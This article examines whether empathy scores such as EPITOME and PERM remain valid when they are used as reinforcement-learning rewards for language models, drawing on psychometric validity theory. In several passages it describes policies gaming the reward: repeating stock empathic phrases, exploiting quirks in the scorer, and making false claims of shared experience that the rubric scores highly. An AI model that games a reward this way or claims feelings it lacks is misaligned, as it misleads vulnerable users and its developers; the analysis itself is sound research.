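# Construct validity of psychological constructs used as reward targets for language models

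## How a psychological theory becomes a training reward

In psychology, a construct is an attribute, such as empathy, intelligence or politeness, that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of people, but it now applies to language models because developers turn psychological theories of empathy, politeness or warmth into scores and train models to raise those scores. Some of these models are commercial products. In its announcement of Grok 4.1, xAI described optimizing the model's style and personality with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score higher, and using other AI models to do the scoring.

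One widely used score comes from research on online peer support, where untrained volunteers answer posts from people in distress. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, introduced EPITOME, a scheme for rating how much empathy a written reply communicates. They illustrate it with replies to a single post, "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

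A rater reads the post and the reply and looks for three "communication mechanisms" in the reply. Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations communicate an understanding of what the person who wrote the post is feeling or going through. Explorations are attempts to find out about feelings that the post leaves unstated. The rater scores each mechanism 0 if it is absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong.

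| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

The strong versions name the emotion or experience, while the weak versions only hint at it. A reply that gives only advice ("Try talking to friends") or only information scores 0 on all three. The three ratings add up to a total between 0 and 6. Together, the three strong examples make a sixteen-word reply that would score 6. Real replies on TalkLife, the peer-support network that supplied most of the data, averaged 1.09.

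A phrase such as "This must be terrifying" is a marker, an observable feature of text that is treated as a sign of the construct. The procedure that turns empathy into a number from 0 to 6 is an operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, warn that people who build computational systems tend to treat a construct and its operationalization as the same thing, which makes any mismatch between them hard to see. One of their examples is teacher effectiveness, which many US school districts infer from changes in students' test scores. Empathy in text is easier to confuse with its score than good teaching is with a rise in test scores, because the empathy score is based on things an empathic person might well write.

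### From theory to scorer

Turning a theory of empathy into a machine that can score replies takes several steps, and each can lose part of the theory. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, distinguishes between the broad "background concept", the explicit definition that researchers settle on, the instruments, and the measurements. This lets researchers debate what a word should mean separately from whether an instrument works.

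Defining empathy already leaves out much of it. The older scales that Sharma and colleagues adapted were used for face-to-face conversation and often relied on tone of voice, which text lacks. EPITOME also covers only expressed empathy, which a reader can code from the words of a reply, and not perceived empathy, which is what the seeker feels on receiving it. Sharma and colleagues give two sensible reasons for this choice. Asking people in distress to rate their helpers carries ethical risks, and psychotherapy research has found that expressed empathy correlates strongly with good outcomes, although that correlation comes from human helpers.

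*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) narrows the concept differently. It scores all three phases of the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's "empathy cycle", in which a supporter takes in another person's state, the supporter expresses that understanding, and the other person receives it. Its scoring guide lists "I know how you feel" as an example of weak, formulaic expression, whereas EPITOME awards a point for the nearly identical "I understand how you feel". Both scores are called empathy, but training a model on EPITOME's would tend to encourage a sentence that training on PERM's would tend to discourage.

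The next step is to write a coding manual, which contains the questions that raters answer. EPITOME defines emotional reactions as emotions that the supporter experiences after reading the post. Raters have only the text, so they judge whether the response expresses or alludes to such emotions, not whether the supporter felt them. Similarly, a conjecture about the seeker's feelings counts as an interpretation, and none of the manual's main questions covers whether the conjecture is right. Little is probably lost when the supporters are human volunteers, because someone who writes "This must be terrifying" under a post about an anxiety attack has most likely read the post and thought about it for a moment.

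Eight trained crowdworkers then applied the manual to 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, and agreed with one another well beyond chance. They were third parties who saw only the post and the reply, not how the seeker received it. Only 461 of the 7,062 TalkLife replies contained a strong emotional reaction and only 178 a weak interpretation, so any system trained on these labels has few examples of those grades to learn from.

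People cannot rate every reply that a model produces in training, so developers train a scorer to predict human labels. Sharma and colleagues built theirs from RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text. On TalkLife, it matched the human label for 80% of replies on emotional reactions and about 87% on interpretations and explorations. These figures somewhat overstate the scorer's ability. For example, 79% of the test replies contained no interpretation, so a scorer that always answered "none" would have matched 79% of the interpretation labels. The scorer also mistook "You are not alone" for a strong interpretation and confused offers to talk with explorations of the seeker's feelings.

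The most telling result comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributed. When Sharma and colleagues trained the scorer on replies alone, without the posts from people in distress that they answered, accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points on any mechanism. Macro-F1, which gives rare grades the same weight as common ones, fell further, by 4 points for interpretations on TalkLife and 8 for explorations on Reddit, so the posts did contribute something. But it is hard to call a scorer that is nearly as accurate without the post a measure of understanding, even if it is a decent detector of the phrases people use to express understanding.

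A scorer may also fail on text unlike its training data, so its accuracy on familiar text can overstate how well it will judge other text. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on training models for emotional conversation, reports that an empathy scorer agreed with human preferences 93.3% of the time on material like its training data, but 69% of the time on replies from a different language model, Kimi-K2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a judge on the same two sets, agreed 89% and 92% of the time. Qwen3-32B, another general-purpose model, fell from 78% to 57% even though it had none of the scorer's empathy training, so that training alone does not explain the scorer's drop.

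### From scorer to reward and policy

Developers have two main ways to use such material to train a language model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies by predicting them word by word, which requires no score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the terms of reinforcement learning using a thermostat that learns to control a heater. The policy is the rule by which it turns the heater on or off at a given temperature. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random, and over many trials it settles on the behavior that collects the most reward. For a language model, the situation is the user's message, the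 action is the reply, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. The thermostat's reward depends directly on the room temperature, which is what its owner cares about, whereas an empathy reward depends on markers of empathy.

When no simple formula will do, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to output a number for any reply. Its training data are often comparisons. Lambert gives the case of someone panicking about a presentation, with one blunt reply and one warm, supportive one. Raters would choose between such replies, and the reward model learns to give the chosen one a higher score. Training then looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

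E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to message x, and E is its average over many messages and replies. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model π₀. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets training move the policy further to raise the reward. Optimization pressure is the amount of such movement allowed, and it distinguishes a score used as a target from the same score used as a test.

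Three sources of reward recur in work on empathy and related constructs:

- A classifier trained on human labels scores each reply, as in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (2021), which used reinforcement learning to rewrite peer-support posts.
- An LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to grade another model's output, applies a rubric, or written list of criteria; PERM uses one with a five-point scale.
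- A simulated user, a language model playing a person with a background and a hidden intention, reports how it feels, as in the system of Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, where the simulated user's final emotion score out of 100, divided by 100, is the reward.

The judgment must become a single number, whatever its source, and the way scores are combined implies assumptions about the construct. EPITOME adds its scores, so two strong mechanisms make up for a missing third. In PERM, Wang and colleagues take the harmonic mean of their three scores, which a single low value pulls down sharply. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. They then subtract a penalty for verbose, repetitive or flattering replies, to keep the model from making a show of empathy at the expense of coherent and informative conversation.

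Using fixed weights also assumes that people want the same things throughout a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disputes this and proposes a system that rewrites the criteria and their weights at every turn. *MICA* (2026) measures how far a simulated user is from having their emotional needs met and bases the reward on the change in that distance from one turn to the next. If the reward were based on the remaining distance, a poor reply late in a conversation that was going well would still get credit.

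Training then changes the policy, and the loss here differs from that in the earlier steps, which all dealt with a given body of text. Training produces new text, selected because it scores well. Any way of writing that raises the score becomes more frequent, whether it reflects a better grasp of the seeker's situation or exploits a quirk of the scorer. *Echo-N1* reports a version of this. With a reward based on the outcome alone, the empathy score quickly hit its ceiling, and performance on held-out examples then declined. A fuller reward gave steady improvement throughout training, so the decline was not inevitable.

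### The question

Fair evidence suggests that EPITOME tracked something real among human writers. Sharma and colleagues found that strongly empathic replies on TalkLife drew 45% more likes from seekers than replies with no empathy. Strong explorations, however, drew 44% fewer likes than replies without them, though they brought 47% more responses. Seekers were also 79% more likely to start following a supporter after an exchange that scored at least 1. These are correlations, and a like is weak evidence that a seeker felt understood.

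Wallach and colleagues hold that an instrument valid in one context may not be valid in another, and that its users have to examine its validity again whenever they move it. Earlier evidence of validity therefore does not settle whether the instrument is valid in training. An example from Jacobs and Wallach shows why an incentive creates a new context. When someone's height is measured repeatedly with a ruler, the errors roughly cancel. Errors in the heights people report on dating websites do not, because both men and women overstate their height, men more so. Both are measures of height, but people on the dating site gain from reporting a higher number.

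Does a score that tracked the construct in human text still track it in text produced to maximize the score? The answer could depend on the construct, the source of reward and the amount of optimization pressure. The construct and the score could also rise together for a while before the score stops tracking the construct.

The EPITOME study shows the problem on a small scale, with people instead of a model. Sharma and colleagues gave three computer science students with no counseling training some low-scoring replies, the scorer's ratings, and advice on raising them. The advice included stock phrases such as "This must be terrible". After the students rewrote the replies, the average total score rose from 0.8 to 3.0. One original reply only recommended meditation for anxiety. In the rewrite, the student first said they had struggled with the same thing and were pained to hear about it, then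 recommended meditation. The score would have gone up even if the student had never struggled with anxiety and the seeker found the new reply no kinder.

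## What construct validity requires of a score

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what it takes for a score to measure something. Whether the students who rewrote those peer-support replies made them more empathic, or only raised their scores, depends on who is right. So does the evidence a developer needs to use a score as a reward.

### A place in a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for psychologists who had no sure standard to check a test against. An employer can judge a test with blocks by how well it predicts job performance, regardless of what the test measures. Psychologists have no such standard for an anxiety test, because no single observable thing is anxiety.

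Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the difference between predicting an outcome and measuring a construct with an imaginary test. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Someone can use the test to predict sweating without knowing what it measures. But if they claim it measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more over exams. Cronbach and Meehl then add more imaginary findings. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense someone is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety is now the better explanation, because a test of ambition should correlate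 with career aims.

Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws in which a construct appears a nomological network. The laws may connect constructs to each other or to things people can observe, but a construct that has no link to anything observable is not admissible. A sketchy network leaves the construct vague. A network for empathy might say that people who receive empathic replies feel understood, reveal more and come back. The likes and follows that Sharma and colleagues counted on TalkLife test a small part of this network. Replies with strong explorations drew fewer likes than replies without them, which could mean that the score handles explorations incorrectly or that a like is a poor sign of feeling understood. Cronbach and Meehl allow for both explanations, since they hold that when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. They also warn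 test developers that always blaming the theory leads to "delusion" unless they go on to use a better theory.

Their remarks on coaching are the closest to the case of a reward. Suppose coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test. The test still has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if their schoolwork also improves, but its validity is poor if they have only become better at taking the test. Reinforcement learning on an empathy score is a very thorough form of coaching. By this reasoning, a higher score after training proves little until someone checks whether the things that should go with empathy have also improved. Training could still succeed, since a policy might learn to write replies that both score higher and leave people feeling better understood.

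### Agreement between different methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) used a table of correlations to check claims about what a test measures. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit" because its scores reflect both the trait and the method used to measure it. Scores on an honesty questionnaire, for example, partly reflect honesty and partly reflect how people tend to answer questionnaires. To separate the two, a researcher measures several traits by several methods. Measures of the same trait should correlate even when the methods differ (convergent evidence). They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, including different traits measured by the same method (discriminant evidence).

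Many measures fail. One of Campbell and Fiske's examples uses data from the 1930s on schoolchildren, who took a word-association test and whose classmates also rated them. These are the correlations for two of the traits:

| | Courtesy (classmates) | Honesty (classmates) | Courtesy (word test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (classmates) | 0.74 | | |
| Courtesy (word test) | 0.13 | 0.14 | |
| Honesty (word test) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

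The two measures of courtesy correlate only 0.13, while classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate 0.74. The classmates probably based both ratings on a general opinion of each child, which psychologists call a halo effect. The word test was also too unreliable to correlate strongly with anything, but that does not explain why classmates' ratings of the two traits were so similar.

A measure can also fail by correlating too strongly with measures of a different construct. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed part of a 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Its three subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with each other, but between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness. The test seems to have been an ordinary intelligence test with social content. An empathy score would have a similar problem if it correlated as strongly with fluent or pleasant writing as with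 other measures of empathy.

Campbell and Fiske use the same idea to separate validity from reliability. They define reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. The match between Sharma and colleagues' scorer and human labels is near the reliability end, since they trained the scorer on labels from the same coding manual. The behavior of the people who received the replies is better evidence of validity because it is a more independent source.

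### Validity for a purpose

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) extends validity to the use of scores, defining it as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on them. On this view, a test is not valid in itself. Scores depend on the questions, the people answering and the setting, so whether they mean the same thing in a new group or setting always has to be tested. Even with good general evidence of what a score means, a practical use may also need evidence that the score is relevant to the purpose and useful in that setting.

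Messick lists six aspects of validity: content, the processes behind responses, the structure of the scoring, generalizability, relations to other measures, and consequences. The structural aspect bears directly on how developers build rewards, since a score should combine behaviors according to what is known about how they combine in the construct. EPITOME's simple sum and PERM's harmonic mean therefore both need to be justified by a theory of empathy rather than by convenience.

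Consequences are the most disputed item on the list. Messick counts the social effects of using a test as evidence about its validity, but he holds that a bad effect counts against validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement. For example, lonely users might become dependent on a chatbot trained on an empathy score. If the score rewarded flattery, and the flattery made them dependent, the measurement was at fault. If the chatbot's replies were as empathic as the score suggested and users became dependent anyway, the score may still be valid, and the mistake may have been the decision to deploy the chatbot.

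Michael Kane, another validity theorist, suggested validating a proposed interpretation and use of a score by writing out the argument for it. Messick describes Kane's 1992 example, a test that colleges use to place students in remedial algebra or calculus. Kane identified seven assumptions that connect a student's score to a placement, and used them to decide which evidence was needed most. Messick objects that the argument may leave something out. Kane's seven assumptions did not cover how the test adds up its points. A total score lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another, but calculus may require both.

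An argument of this kind for an empathy reward would include at least these assumptions:

1. Raters' labels reflect how empathic a reply is.
2. The scorer reproduces those labels.
3. It continues to do so on replies that the policy writes during training.
4. People are better off receiving replies that score higher.

Sharma and colleagues offer evidence for the second assumption and, for human writers, some evidence for the first and fourth. They did not need the third, which arises only when someone uses the scorer as a reward. The third is also the most in doubt, because the empathy scorer in *Echo-N1* agreed with human preferences much less often on replies from an unfamiliar language model. For both Messick and Kane, then, a developer who turns a research measure into a reward must justify that new use, however good the original research was.

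Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a psychological scale that works for people is not valid for a language model just because the model can answer it plausibly. In one study that Lin cites, many of the models' apparent moral preferences reversed when researchers relabeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". In another, models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Few people would respond in either of these ways, so designers of tests for humans have little reason to guard against them.

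Lin also argues that stronger claims need more evidence. A researcher who uses a model to classify text may need to show only that it does so accurately and reliably, but one who claims that a model has a psychological trait needs to show much more. The same applies to reports of empathy training. A good classifier can support the claim that a policy now writes more replies with markers of empathy, but it cannot by itself show that the policy has become more empathic.

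### Whether the attribute causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that validity theory had become needlessly complicated. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid by this definition because a change in temperature makes the mercury rise or fall. The date predicts the temperature in Oslo fairly well, but it is not a valid measure of temperature, because warm weather does not change the date.

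Messick treats validity as a judgment that people make from evidence, and it can change as evidence comes in. Borsboom and colleagues treat it as a fact about the test and the world, which may hold before anyone has evidence for it. Unlike Messick's, their definition excludes the consequences of using a test, so a thermometer would still measure temperature even if a school used it to grade pupils.

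Under the causal definition, researchers should look for how an attribute such as anxiety or empathy produces the response to a test. Nobody can observe this directly, so in practice researchers will still rely partly on the correlations that Cronbach and Meehl recommend. But even a tidy pattern of correlations may have some other cause.

If a developer shows, with good evidence from users, that higher-scoring replies comfort people in distress, Messick could accept using the score to choose comforting replies, provided the developer interpreted it that way. Borsboom and colleagues could also accept it as a measure of how comforting a reply is. They would accept it as a measure of the model's empathy only if the model had empathy and that empathy affected the score. The two views agree about training more than they seem to. Among human volunteers, differences in concern and understanding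 presumably cause some of the differences in EPITOME scores. When a policy's scores rise during training, the training causes the rise, but whether it does so through anything like empathy is a separate question.

Kane's method is probably the most practical for a developer choosing a reward, because it turns a general worry about validity into a list of things to test. The causal definition is better for identifying claims that go beyond their evidence.

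### Two ways a score can go wrong

Messick identifies two main threats to validity and thinks that both are present in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that the score leaves out part of the construct. EPITOME's treatment of interpretations is an example. Suppose someone writes that they are dreading a visit from their father. "You must be frightened of him" and "You must be worried about how ill he'll look" are both definite guesses about their feelings, and a rater could give both a 2 even if only one of them, or neither, is right. On most accounts, being right about what another person feels is a large part of empathy, and the score does not include it.

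A score has construct-irrelevant variance when it varies with things outside the construct. Empathy tests had this problem in the early 1950s, when many researchers measured empathy by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl report a mathematical analysis showing that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general, so they were not evidence of an ability to read a particular person. A judge who always guessed the most common answer could do well without paying attention to anyone. Sharma and colleagues' scorer has a similar weakness, because it hardly needed the post that a reply answered.

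Irrelevant variance can lower or raise scores. A history test written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores that understate their knowledge of history. Messick calls the opposite problem "construct-irrelevant easiness", where something in the test lets people do well without the ability, as when a reading test uses a passage that some of them already know. This kind is more worrying for a reward, because if a stock phrase earns points in any conversation, the policy can keep repeating it. Underrepresentation is harder to notice, because a policy can get worse at whatever the score leaves out without losing any reward.

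Some irrelevant influences on scores are specific to language models. Psychologists often use factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain scores on many tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), the "capabilities" that factor analysis finds in language models' benchmark results are often proxies for model size. People have no parameter count, so methods developed for testing them don't account for model size.

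What counts as irrelevant also depends on the construct. Messick points out that communication skill is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", which US mathematics teachers defined to include it. Similarly, warm wording is part of empathy as EPITOME defines it, but it can distort a score meant to measure whether a reply shows an understanding of someone's situation. A developer has to decide which of these the reward should measure before anyone can tell whether the score is contaminated.

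### One name for several constructs

Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists who both study "aggressiveness". One means open assault on other people, while the other also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name.

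Scores for empathy probably don't all measure the same thing. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) compares 18 prediction tasks from nine English datasets that researchers use to study empathy. In one dataset, people read a news article, filled in a questionnaire about their own feelings and wrote a short essay. The task is to predict their questionnaire score from the essay. In another, trained annotators gave condolences on Reddit a single rating for how well the writer seemed to share the other person's view of the situation. A third labels sentences by their purpose, such as consoling, encouraging or questioning. The first task concerns a writer's feelings, the second a reader's judgment and the third a type of remark, so a model can do well on one without learning much about the others.

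Lahnala and colleagues tested how much the tasks have in common by training a model on one task and then a second, and comparing it with a model trained only on the second. They did this for all 306 ordered pairs of tasks, using small trainable additions to RoBERTa, the language model also used in Sharma and colleagues' scorer. If the tasks drew on a common construct, training on one should often improve performance on another.

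Training a model first on another task rarely produced a statistically significant improvement, and significant harm was much more common. For instance, when a model was trained directly on the Reddit condolences, its predictions correlated 0.43 with the human ratings. Training first on identifying emotions in conversations cut the correlation to 0.26, while training first on conversations rated for how far speakers put themselves in a victim's place raised it to 0.49. Even within a single dataset, EPITOME, training first on emotional reactions lowered the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) on interpretations from 0.63 to 0.56.

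Lahnala and colleagues also examined what made transfer better or worse. Two of them rated each task from 1 to 5 on how detailed its definition of empathy was, how closely its labels matched that definition, and how likely its setting was to bring out empathy. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the change in performance from these ratings and other features, and measured each feature's importance by how much worse the predictions became when that feature was scrambled. Differences in the detail of the definition mattered most (0.399), followed by differences in the match between labels and definition (0.292) and the source of the data (0.228). Two standard measures of similarity between datasets or tasks contributed almost nothing.

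Lahnala and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how they relate to empathy. "Direct" tasks predict specific components of it, "abstract" tasks compress it into broad ratings, and "adjacent" tasks predict something related, such as emotion. Training on direct tasks first was the most likely to improve performance on other tasks. Performance on abstract tasks never improved significantly, whatever the model had been trained on first. They classed all three EPITOME tasks as abstract because outside readers grade each mechanism only as absent, weak or strong.

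This is good evidence that the datasets are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence about why. Extra training can interfere with a model even when two tasks share a construct, and essays differ from Reddit threads in many ways besides their treatment of empathy. The ratings and the groups also depend on the researchers' judgment. The two raters agreed closely about definitions and labels, but much less about which settings bring out empathy. Lahnala and colleagues say the advantage of direct tasks is not yet large enough to show that such tasks would be useful for building new datasets.

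If a developer trains a model on one empathy score and it also improves on another, the gain is some evidence that the training worked, because the second score is a partly independent check. If the second score does not change, the training may have failed, or the two scores may never have measured the same thing. Developers cannot rely on psychology for an agreed definition of empathy. Lahnala and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by the psychologists Judith Hall and Rachel Schwartz, who found that researchers often defined empathy inconsistently and often used measures that matched their own definitions poorly.

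### How often researchers check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers who build tests for language models handle these problems. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper.

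Of the papers, 53.4% presented some evidence that their benchmark measured what its name suggested. This count is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured what users want better than earlier ones did. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is the minimum for convergent evidence, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

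The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined their target phenomenon, but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Contested definitions were common in benchmarks for alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, with "harmlessness" as one example. Definitions of empathy and warmth would surely be contested too. In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon had several parts, so a single total could hide a gain in one part and a loss in another.

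The review has limits. Most papers were coded by only one reviewer, and agreement on the 46 papers reviewed twice was moderate (0.524 after correcting for chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. Finally, it covers benchmarks, which researchers publish for others to inspect, whereas a company can keep its reward private and so prevent outsiders from examining its validity.

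Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists ever carried out the program that Cronbach and Meehl laid out, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. A developer who bases a reward on a well-known scale may be using one that nobody has properly validated, even for people.

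## What a model could lack while showing every sign of empathy

Anyone who says a model has learned the markers of empathy without the substance has to say what the substance is. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that researchers should stop looking for "true" empathy and specify which capabilities a given system has. People use "empathy" to mean at least four things, and a model could have some and lack others.

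| Sense | Meaning | Missing when | Can text alone show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed empathy | The words communicate warmth or understanding | The reply has no such words | Yes |
| Perceived empathy | The recipient feels understood | The recipient feels misread, however kind the words | No, someone has to ask the recipient |
| Functional empathy | The reply depends on an accurate reading of this person's state | The responder would have written the same thing to someone in a different state | One reply cannot, but replies to varied situations can |
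| Felt empathy | The responder shares the person's feeling or cares about them | The responder feels nothing | No |

### Who holds each view

Sharma and colleagues built EPITOME to measure expressed empathy. If the construct is the words themselves, a reply with every marker of empathy lacks nothing. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, which compares how experts, crowdworkers and language models rate supportive conversations. They deliberately set aside empathy as a trait of the responder, but they still define empathic communication partly by its goal of making the other person feel understood, and they note that raters cannot observe intentions in a transcript. Researchers seem to care about the words mostly as evidence of something else, or as a means to it.

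Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, treat empathy as something two people do together, so they also measure how a listener takes a remark. Their raters judged one remark from each of about 2,000 customer-service conversations. They recorded what the remark was doing, such as apologizing or explaining, and rated how engaged, understanding, sympathetic and helpful the speaker would seem, on a five-point scale. Remarks that expressed sympathy averaged 3.48 for perceived sympathy, against 3.04 for other remarks, but hardly differed in perceived helpfulness (3.87 and 3.86). Remarks that clarified something scored higher than other remarks on perceived understanding (4.11 against 3.95), a larger gap than for remarks that expressed sympathy (4.01 against 3.94). The raters were outsiders guessing at customers' reactions, so this is only indirect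 evidence about perceived empathy.

Perceived empathy can also change while the text stays the same. People who don't know the source tend to judge language models' replies to be more empathic than the average person's. But most feel less heard once they learn a message came from an AI, according to research that Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) review in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*.

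Functional empathy is close to what psychologists call cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person feels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) asks whether a language model represents the user's emotional state and uses that representation in its reply, or whether its empathic language comes from surface statistics. In the early 1950s, researchers who had a judge predict a stranger's questionnaire answers were also looking for something like functional empathy.

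Philosophers who speak of genuine empathy often mean felt empathy. In The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, Catrin Misselhorn's first criterion for empathy is that the empathizer feels what the other person's emotion is like in that situation. Many users seem to agree. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described chatbots' empathy as a simulation, and most thought chatbots lacked resonance and care.

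Questionnaires cannot show whether a model feels anything. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that language models did well on standard tests of cognitive empathy but scored well below people on affective empathy, the emotional side. However, a model's answers about its feelings are only text, and a developer could train it to give different ones.

Perry (2023) argues for the claim in the title of *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. Tagesson and Stenseke, in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that this position is partly an attitude, and that the same doubt, taken far enough, would apply to other people's feelings too. They are right that nobody can prove what another person feels, but people have similar bodies and lives, which is a reason to believe a friend who claims to share a feeling. That reason doesn't extend to a language model.

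### Two responders, one transcript

Suppose a woman is bitterly disappointed at missing a promotion and tells two responders, who both answer, "You must be so disappointed." The first, the attentive responder, would have answered differently if she had been relieved and said so. The second, the fixed responder, would have written the same sentence to anyone who mentioned a missed promotion.

Under EPITOME, both replies are strong interpretations, so they are equal in expressed empathy. They are also equal in perceived empathy, as long as the woman believes the same things about who or what wrote each reply. They differ in functional empathy. Felt empathy could be present or absent in either case, since a tender-hearted fixed responder might be close to tears every time, and an attentive one might feel nothing.

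A tester couldn't tell the two responders apart from this transcript, but could do so by changing the woman's situation and reading the new replies. A careful tester would also reword her message without changing how she feels, because a responder might react only to the word "relieved". Some of this testing happens in any long conversation. As people add details and correct misunderstandings, the fixed responder eventually says something that doesn't fit.

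Lin describes a language model that behaved much like the fixed responder. In a faux pas test, the test-taker has to recognize that a character didn't know their remark was hurtful. LLaMA2-70B, a model from 2023, did better on this test than both humans and GPT-4, but it was biased toward saying that characters didn't know. When researchers added stories implying that the character did know, the model did not adjust its answers.

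Changing the test can also reveal an ability that the original hid. GPT-4 would not commit to an answer when researchers asked directly whether a character knew something, but it answered correctly when they asked which was more likely. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a case in which GPT-4's accuracy on a test about mistaken beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. GPT-4 is an old model, and we can infer little about current models from its failures. But the results show why a high score on one fixed set of situations is weak evidence of functional empathy.

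### What causes the words

Whether EPITOME meets Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity for human writers depends on which sense of empathy it is meant to measure. Reading a post accurately would plausibly help someone write a specific and sensible interpretation.

Even among people, a score for empathic wording may depend more on skill than on feeling. Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to comfort a language model that played someone with a personal or work problem, and used an LLM judge to score what they wrote. Participants reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it, and their ratings of their own general empathy were unrelated to how well they communicated it. The person in trouble was fictional, which may have weakened the link between feeling empathy and expressing it.

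A policy may also write "This must be terrifying" because replies with such phrases scored well during training, and the phrase looks the same as it would from someone who understood. Lin calls this kind of problem "mechanistic substitution", meaning that the process behind an answer differs from the one people assume when they interpret the score. Lin compares it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture.

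Pressure from the scorer explains how the policy got its habits, but what it writes to a particular user may also depend on a reading of that user's state. People also learn to offer condolences partly because others approve, and they may still understand grief perfectly well. A history of reward therefore does not show that a model lacks functional empathy, but it does weaken the usual inference from words to understanding. We make that inference because people who write such things have generally understood something.

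Sharma and colleagues' scorer was nearly as accurate when it wasn't shown the seeker's post, so a model that gives fixed responses could probably score almost as well as one that attends to the seeker. Training on that score would do little to make a model attentive. A reward that dropped whenever a reply misjudged the person's state would do much more, and some developers hope to get such a reward from simulated users.

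### Claims of shared experience

Under EPITOME, a reply can get the top score for interpretation, 2, even if it is false. One of its examples of a strong interpretation is "I also have anxiety attacks at times which makes me really terrified", written in reply to the post about an oncoming anxiety attack. Sharma and colleagues reason that describing a similar experience communicates understanding. This makes sense for a human volunteer, because someone who has had anxiety attacks knows what they are like. The same sentence would be false coming from a language model, which has never had one, but a rater who followed the scheme would still give it that score.

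Other researchers also encourage such statements. The list of support strategies in Wang and colleagues' *RLVER* describes self-disclosure as "essentially a deeper empathy". One of its examples is a supporter who recalls crying under the quilt in the last year of high school. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) reports that a support system scored lower when researchers removed self-disclosure from its replies or reworded it as other people's experience. But the score for sharing experiences fell the most, so the drop partly reflects the choice of measures.

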